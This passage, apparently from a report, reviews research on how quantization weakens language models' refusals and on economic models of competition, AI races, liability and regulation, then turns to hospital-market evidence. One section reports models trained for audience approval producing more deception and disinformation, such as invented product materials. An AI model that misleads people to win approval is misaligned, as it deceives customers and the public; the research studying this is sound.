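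Quantization can change which requests the model itself refuses. A 4-bit version rounds each of the model's weights to one of sixteen values. Whether a model refuses depends heavily on the first few tokens of its reply, so small changes from rounding can turn a refusal into a helpful answer, or the reverse. Customers notice bad writing more readily than weaker refusals, so a host may check only the writing.

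*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether a quality check is enough to show that a quantized model is safe. The study covered 51 combinations of model and precision, using six small models from four families. It measured quality mainly by comparing the models' answers with reference texts. It also measured their truthfulness, bias, resistance to jailbreaks and how often they refused harmful requests.

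Kadadekar looked for "hidden danger", where quality fell by no more than 2 percentage points while refusals fell by at least 10, and found it in nine combinations. AWQ and GPTQ in the table are 4-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to round a model's numbers. The other two versions use the GGUF file format, which is common on personal computers. All changes are in percentage points.

| Model and size in billions of parameters | Method | Change in quality score | Change in refusals |
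|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral, 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral, 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |

A host that checked only quality could have approved all nine. Seven of them are among the study's 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions. By the main judge's count, none of the 4-bit GGUF versions changed refusals by more than 3 points, so the number of bits does not explain the pattern.

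The study has important limits. Its largest models have about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than most commercial models, and it used only single requests in English. Language models judged the answers, and no person checked them. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 89.9% of 11,470 answers, and all nine cases still held under its judgments. The quality score also looks crude. It rose by more than 8 points in the two cases with the largest loss of refusals, though rounding a model's numbers is unlikely to have made it much better at writing. A thorough check of the model's usefulness might have caught some of these failures.

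### Why small-model tests disagree

Other researchers have found much smaller effects. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma gave safe answers to 92.9% of test prompts at full precision, 93.7% with AWQ and 93.4% with GPTQ. Another method, SmoothQuant, broke the model so badly that almost none of its answers were valid, but any test of quality would reveal that failure.

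*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B with two 4-bit versions of the same model. The original complied with 14.7% of unsafe requests, the version made by simple rounding with 19%, and the version made with AWQ with 11%. With only 300 requests, these differences could be due to chance. Compliance in a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, rose from 56.7% to 77.6% at 4 bits, but some of this apparent compliance was probably gibberish, since the paper classed 42% of the model's replies as incoherent because they were so repetitive.

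The question matters in medicine because hospitals often cannot send patients' records to an outside service, and a small quantized model can run on their own computers. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) tested five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The tests included 450 harmful medical requests that a model should refuse.

Qwen2.5-7B refused 37.3% of these requests at 16 bits and 30.7% at 4 bits. Its refusals therefore fell by about a sixth, although its scores on medical exam questions hardly changed. The refusal rate of Meditron-7B, a medical model, fell from 10.2% to 7.3%, a difference of only 13 requests. A third model refused slightly more at 4 bits. A program identified refusals by looking for keywords, a method that can miscount them.

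The choice of model mattered more than the precision. At 16 bits, refusal rates ranged from 10.2% to 74.9% across models, so a hospital would lose far more safety by picking the wrong model than by quantizing the right one. Twagirayezu and Mitra also found that Qwen2.5-7B's score on emergency cases fell by about a quarter at 4 bits, but they had only 19 such cases and treat the result as preliminary.

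### An experiment on the rounding error

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tried to explain why the results conflict. Refusals may be fragile, so that any disturbance of a given size would shift a model's behaviour in the same direction, or the result may depend on exactly how each number is rounded. Kaya wrote down the main tests before collecting the data for them, which reduces the risk of reporting only the results that looked interesting.

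The study tested three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45% of a set of jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits, but it also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks, so it had not simply become safer. Qwen2.5-3B gave more harmful replies at 4 bits on a different test of how firmly models refuse. An automated judge counted harmful replies to 18% of requests at full precision and 24.2% at 4 bits. Kaya also labelled a sample of replies without knowing which version had produced them, and estimated a larger increase of 19 points, with a margin of error from 6 to 33. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change on either test.

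To find the cause, Kaya calculated the rounding error, which is the difference between each original number and its rounded version. The experiment then built new versions of the models according to

altered number = original number + *a* × rounding error.

Setting *a* to 1 reproduces the 4-bit model, and setting it to −1 reverses every error. Other versions shuffled the errors or replaced them with random ones of the same overall size. The table gives the percentage-point change in harmful replies, as counted by the automated judge.

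| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Standard 4-bit | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Shuffled or random errors, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Reversed errors | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| 4-bit AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| 4-bit GGUF | −1.2 | +2.5 |

The direction of the effect seems to depend on the particular rounding errors, not just their size, at least in these two models. Shuffled and random errors of the same size moved individual versions by several points either way, but the average change was close to zero. Reversing the real errors appeared to reverse the effect, though neither reversed result was statistically significant alone. The effect also grew roughly in proportion to *a*.

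Two studies reached conflicting results on how quantization affects the safety of Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar found that the model refused far fewer harmful requests after AWQ or GPTQ quantization. Kaya found no clear change with AWQ and fewer harmful replies with GPTQ. The studies used different prompts and different quantized files, either of which could explain the disagreement. Both found little change with the 4-bit GGUF format, but that is weak evidence for a general rule, and Kaya found no measure that predicted which versions would change.

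Standard checks for quantization damage can miss this effect. Kaya used a common one, measuring the probability each altered model assigned to the original model's answers to harmless prompts. With half the rounding error (*a* = ½), Llama-3.2-3B barely changed on this measure but complied with 5.8 percentage points fewer of the jailbreak prompts. A rounding error that reduced refusals could presumably pass the same check.

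### What a buyer can infer about a cheaper build

A buyer may read a developer's safety report for a full-precision model and then find a host offering the same model for less. If the host uses 8 bits, the buyer has some reason to expect similar refusals, because Kaya found no significant shift and Twagirayezu and Mitra found little change. If the host uses 4 bits, the developer's results are only a starting point. The refusal rate may have fallen, risen or stayed the same, and the buyer can't tell which from a good quality score or the name of the quantization method.

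The best evidence is a safety test of the version the host runs. Results for another 4-bit version of the same model may not apply, because its rounding errors differ. The quantization studies above used models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they don't show how well refusals survive quantization in very large models.

Without such a test, the buyer can send the same prompts to the cheaper version and the original and compare how often each refuses. Both versions should run with the same settings and no filter, because differences in either could also change the refusal rates. The prompts should include harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because a version that refuses everything would look perfectly safe if tested only on harmful ones.

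A handful of prompts is not enough. Kaya's 8-bit versions changed the judge's verdict on 3 to 10% of requests in one test, but the changes went both ways and largely cancelled out. At 4 bits, the share rose to about 18% for two of the three models. When the overall shift is small, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly

1.96 × √(share of verdicts that change ÷ number of prompts).

When 18% of verdicts change, a test of 100 prompts has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and a test of 1,000 has one of less than 3. The 100-prompt test could easily miss a change as large as Qwen2.5-3B's.

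A host with many versions to check can start with a cheaper test. Kadadekar found that versions that refused less often also tended to word their refusals less consistently. A score based on that wording flagged all nine hidden-danger cases and one borderline case, and left 23 of the 45 altered versions in a low-risk group. Kadadekar developed the score on the same data, so a host would have to recalibrate it for its own models. Even then, a low score would not prove that a version is safe.

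The buyer should ask which exact version of the model the host runs, who made that version, and whether anyone has tested whether it refuses harmful requests. If the host cannot answer, the buyer has little reason to assume the developer's safety results apply to that endpoint.

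## When competition lowers safety in theory, and when it raises it

When one vendor weakens a safeguard and cuts its price, its rivals have to decide whether to follow. Economists and computer scientists have built several models of this decision. Their results differ because they use different assumptions about who pays for accidents, what customers notice and how much a vendor gains by being first.

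### Two vendors and one safeguard

Suppose two vendors sell similar support agents, and each pays staff to review a sample of conversations. If both keep the reviews, each makes a profit of 5. If only one drops them, it can charge less and win customers from the other, so it makes 7 and its rival makes 2. If both drop them, they share the same customers at lower prices, and each makes 4.

| One vendor's profit | Rival keeps reviews | Rival drops reviews |
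|---|---|---|
| Keeps reviews | 5 | 2 |
| Drops reviews | 7 | 4 |

A vendor makes 2 more by dropping the reviews, whatever the rival does. So both drop them and make 4 each, although each would have made 5 if both had kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose a vendor has to pay a charge of 3, perhaps as a fine, if it drops the reviews. Dropping them then earns 4 instead of 7 if the rival keeps its reviews, and 1 instead of 4 if it doesn't. Keeping them is better in both cases, so both vendors keep them and neither pays the charge. Each makes 1 more than it did without the charge, which gives both a reason to support a rule that restricts them. Any charge above 2 would have this effect if vendors were certain to pay it. If the regulator caught only one offender in four, the charge would have to exceed 8.

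Two vendors that compete year after year could also give each other a reason to keep the safeguard. Suppose each keeps its reviews until the other drops them, and then drops its own for good. A vendor that drops them first gains 2 that year and loses 1 in every later year. The later losses are enough to deter a vendor if it values profit next year at least two-thirds as much as the same profit this year. But this works only if each vendor can check on the other's reviews, which are hidden from outsiders.

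*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a similar table to set out the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It notes that only the order of the numbers matters, then disputes that order because racing also increases the dangers to the racer and makes opponents more likely to race. Racing may therefore not be in anyone's interest. Dropping the reviews might not be in the support vendors' interest either. If it led to failures that cost a vendor 3 on average in refunds and lost customers, the vendor would keep the reviews even without a rule.

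### A race that the fastest team wins

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published one of the best-known models of an AI race in 2016. In it, several teams compete to build a powerful AI first. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so

score = *c* − *s*.

The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, every team gets 0 after a disaster, so the model assumes that a disaster hurts them all equally. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team's payoff depends on how hostile the teams are to each other, and is 0 in the most hostile case.

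Suppose that the teams are this hostile and that everyone knows everyone's capability. The second-best team would rather win with almost no precautions than lose, so the best team can afford only as much safety as its lead allows:

risk of disaster = 1 − lead over the second-best team.

A lead of 0.3 means a 70% risk, and a lead of 1 or more means no risk. Teams that know less about one another behave differently. The table shows the average risk the model implies for equally hostile teams with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

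| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous. When all capabilities are public, extra teams shrink the best team's average lead, from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. When no team knows any capabilities, even its own, extra teams lower each team's chance of winning, so each gives up less by taking risks.

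Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous on average when teams know everyone's capabilities than when they know only their own. A team that knows it is barely ahead drops nearly all its precautions. A team that knows it is far ahead can be fully safe, but a lead beyond 1 gives it no further benefit. The extra danger from close races outweighs the extra safety from uneven ones, although with five teams the difference between the two cases is less than a percentage point.

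Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the result about information to an extreme assumption, that even a tiny lead guarantees a win. In their own model of two competitors, a higher score only improves a team's chances, so the team gains less by cutting safety, and public information often makes the race safer. Competitors who learn they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the corner-cutting by those who learn they are close.

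Emery and colleagues also question the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. They find that the race becomes more dangerous as the risk of disaster depends more on the loser's precautions. Losers tend to be weaker teams that have cut more corners, and each side has a reason to leave safety to the other.

A race with one winner describes competition to build a decisive new technology better than it describes the market for support agents, where dozens of vendors sell side by side. But vendors in an ordinary market may gain a lasting advantage by releasing a product first.

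### Releasing early, or waiting for a rival's mistakes

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that have each developed an AI product that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its product now, or test it first and decide later whether to release it. In any period, a firm that has the market to itself earns 1 from a safe product and pays *L* in liability for an unsafe one. Releasing a product reveals whether it is safe, and the firm withdraws it if it is not. A firm that releases a safe product before its rival keeps a share *k* of the market, more than half, after the rival enters.

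The simplest case is one where testing finds every unsafe product. If λ is the chance that a product is unsafe, the expected profit from early release, before counting any advantage over the rival, is

*E* = (1 − λ) − λ*L*.

Choi and colleagues assume that *E* is negative, so the two firms together would do best to wait. If both periods count equally, a firm's gain from getting ahead of its rival is

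*P* = chance that both products are safe × (*k* − ½).

If *P* is larger than the expected loss, each firm releases early whatever it expects the other to do. If *P* is less than half the expected loss, both wait. In between, each firm releases early only if it expects the other to, a pattern the economists attribute to "fear of missing out".

Suppose each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe, there is a 72% chance that both are safe, and an unsafe product costs its maker 4.5. The expected loss from early release is then 0.1. The table gives one firm's total expected profit over both periods.

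| Share an early firm keeps | Both wait | Both release early | Releases alone | Waits while rival releases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | Both wait |
| 60% | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.37 | Both wait or both release |
| 70% | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.30 | Both release |

At 70%, the firms face the same dilemma as the two support vendors. Each does better by releasing early, but both end up with less than if both had waited.

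The firms are also more likely to release early if their products have similar flaws, for instance because both use the same underlying model. An early start is valuable only if the rival's product also turns out to be safe, since otherwise there is no later competitor. In the example, an early firm that keeps 65% of the market gains 0.096 if the two products' flaws are unrelated and 0.12 if they are identical. The expected loss is 0.1, so the firms are certain to release early if the flaws are identical, but might both wait if they are unrelated.

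Similar flaws can have the opposite effect when tests are unreliable. Suppose the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 30% chance that they are unsafe. An unsafe product costs its maker 3, tests catch 85% of unsafe products, and an early firm keeps 55% of the market. Each firm would make 0.25 if both released early and about 0.23 if both waited. But a firm that waits while its rival releases makes 0.32, because it learns from the rival's release, at no cost, whether its own product is safe. The rival makes only 0.19. Neither firm wants to release first, so both wait.

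Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry because the firms make less money than they could, but it may still be good for everyone else. In the model, waiting is usually better when an accident would do great harm to society.

Under the model's formula for liability, a firm should pay *D*/(1 + *C*) for an accident, where *D* is the total harm and *C* is what a safe product is worth to customers beyond what they pay for it. If *D* is 10 and *C* is 1, the firm should pay 5. Making it pay the full 10 would discourage useful releases, because the firm receives only half of the benefit. Correct liability makes two firms' joint interest match the public's, but it doesn't stop them from racing each other. Choi and colleagues therefore see a case for direct rules on risky AI as well.

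The model's most doubtful assumption is that a firm can end the damage by withdrawing an unsafe product. The developer of an open-weight AI model cannot recall downloaded copies. The main version also leaves out price wars, since it assumes that two firms in the market divide the profit that one would have made.

### When the buyer pays for accidents

Competition can favour safety if customers lose money when a model fails. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers one provider that sells a language model to several competing firms. The example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give wrong legal advice about cancellations. Accidents cost the agencies money through fines or a damaged reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can make them rarer by paying for safety training data, and an agency's cost per sale is

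cost = *a* + *b*/(own data + usable part of the provider's data)^β.

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* measures the cost of errors that more training could prevent, and β measures how quickly extra data helps.

An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from the others. The agencies as a group gain nothing when customers merely move between them. Each agency therefore has a stronger reason to invest in safety than the group does. With *m* agencies, its incentive is larger by a factor of

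(2 + γ(*m* − 2))/(2 − γ),

where γ runs from 0, for unrelated services, to 1, for interchangeable ones. With five agencies, a γ of 0.5 and a β of 1, the factor is 2.33, and each agency aims for 53% more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit.

Competing agencies invest more in safety than they would if they coordinated, but each may invest less as their number grows. Each new agency takes sales from the others, so each has less business over which to spread the cost of safety training. In the same example, moving from two agencies to five lowers the amount of data each aims for by 17%.

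The provider's incentive is weaker. Its safety work helps every agency, but it must bargain with each one for a share of the benefit. Suppose it gets half of the gain in every negotiation, charges by subscription, and sells data whose value to the agencies grows with the square root of the amount. If the agencies also buy their own data, the provider buys about a quarter of the amount best for the industry. Tsoy finds that it invests even less when it charges by the token, the most common arrangement among AI vendors.

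In this model, minimum safety standards never reduce safety, whether they apply to the provider or to the agencies. Very strict standards reduce profits, which might slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market. Moving part of the existing liability from the agencies to the provider has no effect on safety, because the provider raises its fees. If the agencies used an open-weight model instead, total investment would generally be lower, since no provider would earn fees by making the model safer.

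Tsoy covers only ordinary errors that become rarer with more training data, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The favourable result also depends on the agencies paying for their accidents. They have no such reason to invest when harm to strangers isn't traced back to them, as with the fraud in the earlier example.

### When a weak rule makes a product less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) found that a minimum standard can reduce safety. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system, a specialist adapts it for a particular use, and each can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

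In a simple version, the revenue equals the final level of safety and each company receives half. Each also pays the square of the safety it adds, so its profit is

profit = ½ × final safety − (safety it adds)².

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist's product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
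| Specialist's product must reach 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer's must reach 0.5 and specialist's 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to the product's safety whatever the developer has done, so the developer has a reason to contribute too. If the law requires a finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, the developer can do nothing and leave the specialist to make up the difference. Safety falls slightly, and the specialist loses nearly all its profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, whenever both companies receive part of the revenue, some rule of this kind backfires.

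A much stronger rule for the specialist doubles safety but leaves the specialist with no profit. When the rule covers both companies, safety doubles and both earn more than they did without regulation. They could not have reached this result through a promise alone, because the specialist would have earned more by breaking it. Like the charge in the two-vendor game, the rule holds each company to a choice that is profitable only if the other makes it too.

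Tsoy attributes the absence of backfiring in the travel agency model to its different treatment of costs, competition and bargaining, but the main reason seems to be how the agencies respond to the provider. They decide how much safety they want in total and make up whatever the provider leaves undone, even without a rule, so a standard below that total changes nothing. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the specialist makes up the difference only when the law requires it, so a standard gives the developer a new way to save money.

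A regulator could look for this difference by asking what product makers do when they receive an AI model with poor safeguards. If they add their own, a weak standard should do little harm. If they sell it as it is, a standard for product makers alone could lead developers to do less about safety. This advice may not hold outside the theoretical model behind it, which has no competing developers and assumes that customers notice and pay for every improvement in safety.

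### Weaker demands on new companies

Safety demands also affect which companies can compete. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) compares an established AI company with a newcomer. Regulators and the public watch the established company closely, so it has to use some of its training data to make its model safer. This makes the model less useful in some ways; for instance, it may hedge too much. The newcomer attracts less attention and can train its model mainly to be useful.

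As a result, the newcomer can match the established company's performance with a limited amount of data, even if its rival has an unlimited supply. When the newcomer faces no safety demands at all, the data it needs are roughly proportional to

(share of the rival's training data used for safety)^(−2/ν),

where ν measures how quickly a model improves with more data. Jagadeesan and colleagues use a value of 0.34, based on research on language models. If the established company had to raise the share from 40% to 50%, the newcomer would need only about a quarter as much data as before.

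When the established company has limited data, the newcomer's advantage depends on the amount. If the established company has little data, the newcomer needs about as much. In a middle range, when the established company's data grow sixteenfold, the amount the newcomer needs grows only eightfold. Beyond that range, more data for the established company doesn't make entry any harder.

Lenient rules for small companies can therefore increase competition, but partly by letting less safe models win customers. The newcomer's advantage shrinks as the demands on the two companies become more alike. It also depends on safety making a model less useful. If developers can add safeguards at little cost, as Anthropic did with its cheaper filters, a newcomer gains less by leaving them out.

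Jagadeesan and colleagues represent an AI model with linear regression, a simple statistical method that fits a straight-line relationship to data. Linear regression reproduces some of the ways language models improve with more data, but it cannot show how large the newcomer's advantage would be in practice. The analysis also measures success by performance alone, so it leaves out customers who would pay more for a safer model.

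### Models trained to win customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what language models learn when developers train them to please an audience. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronic products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

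For each item, a model wrote two versions. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 people with different backgrounds, who commented on both versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the version most of them chose. In a variant, they also trained it to predict the comments. They tested the trained models on new items and had GPT-4o look for deception and other harmful content. The table gives the percentage of texts with each problem before training and after training that included the comments.

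| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresents the product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Social media: encourages harmful behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Nine of the ten rates rose. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. In a post about a bombing, another model gave the death toll as 80, when the news article had reported at least 78.

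Some of the percentage increases are small in absolute terms. Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose by 40%, or about four more misleading pitches in every 1,000. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. When El and Zou trained Llama only on the winning pitches, the simulated customers chose it over the original 56.3% of the time, and misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. When the training included the comments, they chose it 55.9% of the time, and misrepresentation rose by 14%.

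It is also unclear how much the deception helped the models win. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but won hardly any extra sales, and Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation.

Human participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, which is close to the result with simulated customers. But the participants only read the descriptions. A customer who received a watch case made of a different material than described might return it and buy from someone else next time. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on their own knowledge and punish false claims, which might reduce the problem.

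The experiment has other limits. GPT-4o judged the texts, and a human check of 100 examples mostly agreed with its judgments but found that it missed some texts that encouraged harmful behaviour. The models are small, and no companies competed on price or chose how much to spend on safety. The results are evidence that training for approval can make a model less honest, but they do not establish that competition between vendors does so.

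A vendor's own rules can limit what customers train its models to do. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the job because it involved election content. They found no similar restriction on training a model to sell products or attract attention on social media.

### What tips the balance

In the models, the effect of competition depends heavily on who bears the harm. Tsoy's travel agencies invest in safety because they pay for their own accidents. A disaster that hurts everyone gives each developer much less reason to hold back. Suppose two developers could each release a system with a 10% chance of a disaster that would cost each of them 1,000, and the first to release gains 50. A developer that expects its rival to go ahead faces an average loss of 100 whatever it does, so it may as well try to win the 50. Raising the cost of the disaster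 to 10,000 wouldn't change this comparison, although both developers would be better off if neither released the system. The comparison would change if a second release added to the danger, because holding back would then reduce the developer's own risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the race to AGI: when the winner gains a large advantage, no shared catastrophe is large enough to deter the competitors.

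In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn (2026) find a critical market size above which firms race to build AGI even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this makes a disaster more or less likely depends on whether the market is above or below that size. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer can each help in some circumstances.

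Whether buyers can see safety matters just as much. In the two-vendor game, the vendor that drops its reviews wins customers because they notice only its lower price. If they could see the reviews and cared enough about them, the careful vendor might win those customers instead, making 7 while its rival made 2. Both vendors would then keep the reviews without any charge. Anthropic hopes for a similar "race to the top", in which a successful and careful developer pressures others to be safe. *Don't rely on a race to the top* accepts that competition pushes developers to fix unreliable models, because customers complain about them. But missed fraud brings few complaints.

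A vendor gains more from being first if early customers supply data that improve the model, or if its agent learns a customer's habits and becomes hard to replace. If a retailer can switch its support agent to another model in an afternoon, the first vendor gets little lasting advantage and has less reason to release a model before testing it. But easy switching also intensifies price competition, which can lead vendors to cut other safeguards.

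Products can be similar in their flaws or in what they offer customers, and the two kinds of similarity have separate effects. In the model by Choi and colleagues, shared flaws make an early release more tempting, unless a firm would rather learn from its rival's mistakes. In Tsoy's example with five agencies, closer substitutes reduce each agency's investment in safety until γ, the degree of substitutability, reaches about 0.8, because competition lowers its profits. Beyond that point, investment rises slightly because even a small cost advantage wins more business.

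A flaw in a new open-weight model affects every company that hosts it, and customers can easily move between those companies. A host has a reason to offer the model before anyone has tested it thoroughly if it expects to keep its first customers, but if it expects to lose them anyway, it can wait and see what goes wrong at other hosts.

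## What older service markets show about competition and unseen quality

Nobody appears to have measured how competition changes the hidden quality of AI services, but economists have measured this in several older markets. In each, competition varied over time or between places, and researchers later obtained records of outcomes that customers could hardly see, such as deaths after treatment or defaults on debt.

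### English hospitals in the 1990s

In 1991 the British government separated the public bodies that paid for hospital care from the hospitals that provided it. Health authorities and some family doctors received budgets and bought care for their patients under yearly contracts. Hospitals were supposed to charge their average cost, but this rule was hard to enforce for individual services, so buyers could look for lower prices. The family doctors had a reason to save money because they could invest the savings in their practices.

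*Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* (Propper, Burgess and Green, 2000) compared death rates after heart attacks at hospitals with many rivals within travelling distance and hospitals with few, allowing for hospital size and the make-up of the local population. The government had first published these death rates in 1999. They were higher where there was more competition, but the effect was small. Moving from a fairly uncompetitive area to a fairly competitive one raised the death rate by about a fifth of its usual variation between hospitals.

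In a comparison at one point in time, higher death rates in competitive areas could reflect the patients rather than the competition, because inner-city hospitals have the most rivals and also treat poorer and sicker people. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003), in *Competition and Quality*, therefore followed hospitals from 1991 to 1999. The government promoted competition until 1995, played it down for the next two years and then discouraged it. The gap in death rates between the most and least competitive areas was widest around 1995, when competition was at its height. Poverty is unlikely to have risen and fallen on the same schedule. Over the whole period, the extra deaths more than cancelled the benefit of better medical technology, which the trade publication Hospital Healthcare puts at 7%.

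By contrast, competition shortened waiting times, according to the published version of the research, *Competition and quality* (2008). Buyers could easily count the weeks a patient waited, but they had little information about how well hospitals treated heart attacks. Propper and her colleagues concluded that hospitals facing competition had cut back on quality that nobody measured.

The main doubt is whether heart attack deaths are a good measure of overall quality. Heart attacks are emergencies, so buyers could rarely shop around for treatment, and hospitals may have moved money from emergency care to planned operations. If planned operations improved enough, competition could have raised the overall quality of care even though more heart attack patients died.

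### When the government fixed the price

England reintroduced hospital competition in 2006 under different rules. Hospitals had to accept prices set by the Department of Health, and patients could choose where to be treated, at first from five hospitals and by 2008 from any in the public system. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2010) used the reform as a natural experiment, because it exposed hospitals near several others to much more competition but changed little for rural hospitals with no neighbours.

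Propper described the results in Research in Public Policy (2010). The researchers examined about 13 million admissions from before and after the reform. Hospitals that the health regulator had rated highly attracted more patients and drew them from further away. Where patients had more choice, death rates were lower and stays were shorter, and hospitals achieved this without spending more or cutting staff.

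The price rule may explain why the result reversed. An improvement in care that costs a hospital £80,000 a year pays for itself only if it attracts enough extra patients and the hospital makes enough profit on each.

| Situation | Extra patients | Profit per patient | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few rivals | 100 | £500 | £50,000 |
| Many rivals, fixed price | 300 | £500 | £150,000 |
| Many rivals, negotiable price, visible quality | 300 | £200 | £60,000 |
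| Many rivals, negotiable price, hidden quality | 120 | £200 | £24,000 |

When the price is fixed, competition makes the improvement worthwhile, because patients can switch to a better hospital and each one still brings in £500. When the price is negotiable, competition also reduces the profit per patient. If buyers can barely see the improvement, the hospital gains little from making it and is better off cutting its price. A fixed price alone wouldn't solve this problem, since 120 extra patients at £500 each would still bring in only £60,000.

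American evidence supports the same conclusion. In New Jersey, deaths rose after the state stopped regulating hospital prices, according to research that Brekke, Siciliani and Straume (2016) review in *Can competition reduce quality?* Propper and colleagues discuss a study by Kessler and McClellan of elderly heart attack patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme. Hospitals did not compete on price for these patients, and after 1990 competition lowered both the cost of their care and their risk of dying.

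The two English reforms differed in more than price. In the 1990s, health authorities and doctors chose hospitals for patients. In the 2000s, patients chose with help from their doctors, and they had better information. Comparing the reforms therefore cannot show how much of the difference in results came from the price rule. When the government proposed extending the hospital market in 2011, Bevan and Skellern, of the London School of Economics, questioned whether the evidence supported its plans.

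### How competition can lower both price and quality

In economists' standard model of two providers that compete on both price and quality, competition has no effect on quality. When customers can switch more easily, a better service attracts more of them, but prices also fall, and the lower profit on each new customer exactly offsets the larger number gained.

Brekke and colleagues change the prediction with two assumptions. Providers care about quality for its own sake, as many nurses and teachers do, and an extra pound matters more to them when their profits are low. A provider then raises quality until

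cost of a little more quality = ½ × its value to customers + (provider's own concern for quality ÷ value it places on extra money).

The quality a provider supplies has two parts. One is what the profit motive alone would produce, and the other is what the provider adds because it cares. Competition lowers the provider's profit, which makes extra money more valuable to it, so it gives up some of this voluntary quality.

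Suppose that providing quality *q* costs *q*²/2, that customers value each unit of quality at 1, and that a provider's satisfaction is the logarithm of its profit plus *q*/2. If the cost of switching providers falls from 4 to 2, the price falls by 2 and quality drops from 1.16 to 0.83. A provider interested only in profit would supply 0.5 in both cases. Customers are still better off, since they save 2 and lose quality worth 0.33. Brekke and colleagues likewise find that competition can benefit society even though it lowers quality.

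The assumption about money suits small businesses best. In 2010, 58% of England's for-profit care homes belonged to owners with only one or two homes. The assumption may also suit an AI start-up that is short of cash and whose staff care about safety. In a price war, such a company could cut back on voluntary precautions even if its staff cared as much as before. But customers in the model can see quality and bear all its consequences. If they couldn't see it, or if the harm fell on strangers, the lower price would compensate much less for lower quality.

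### Garages that pass polluting cars

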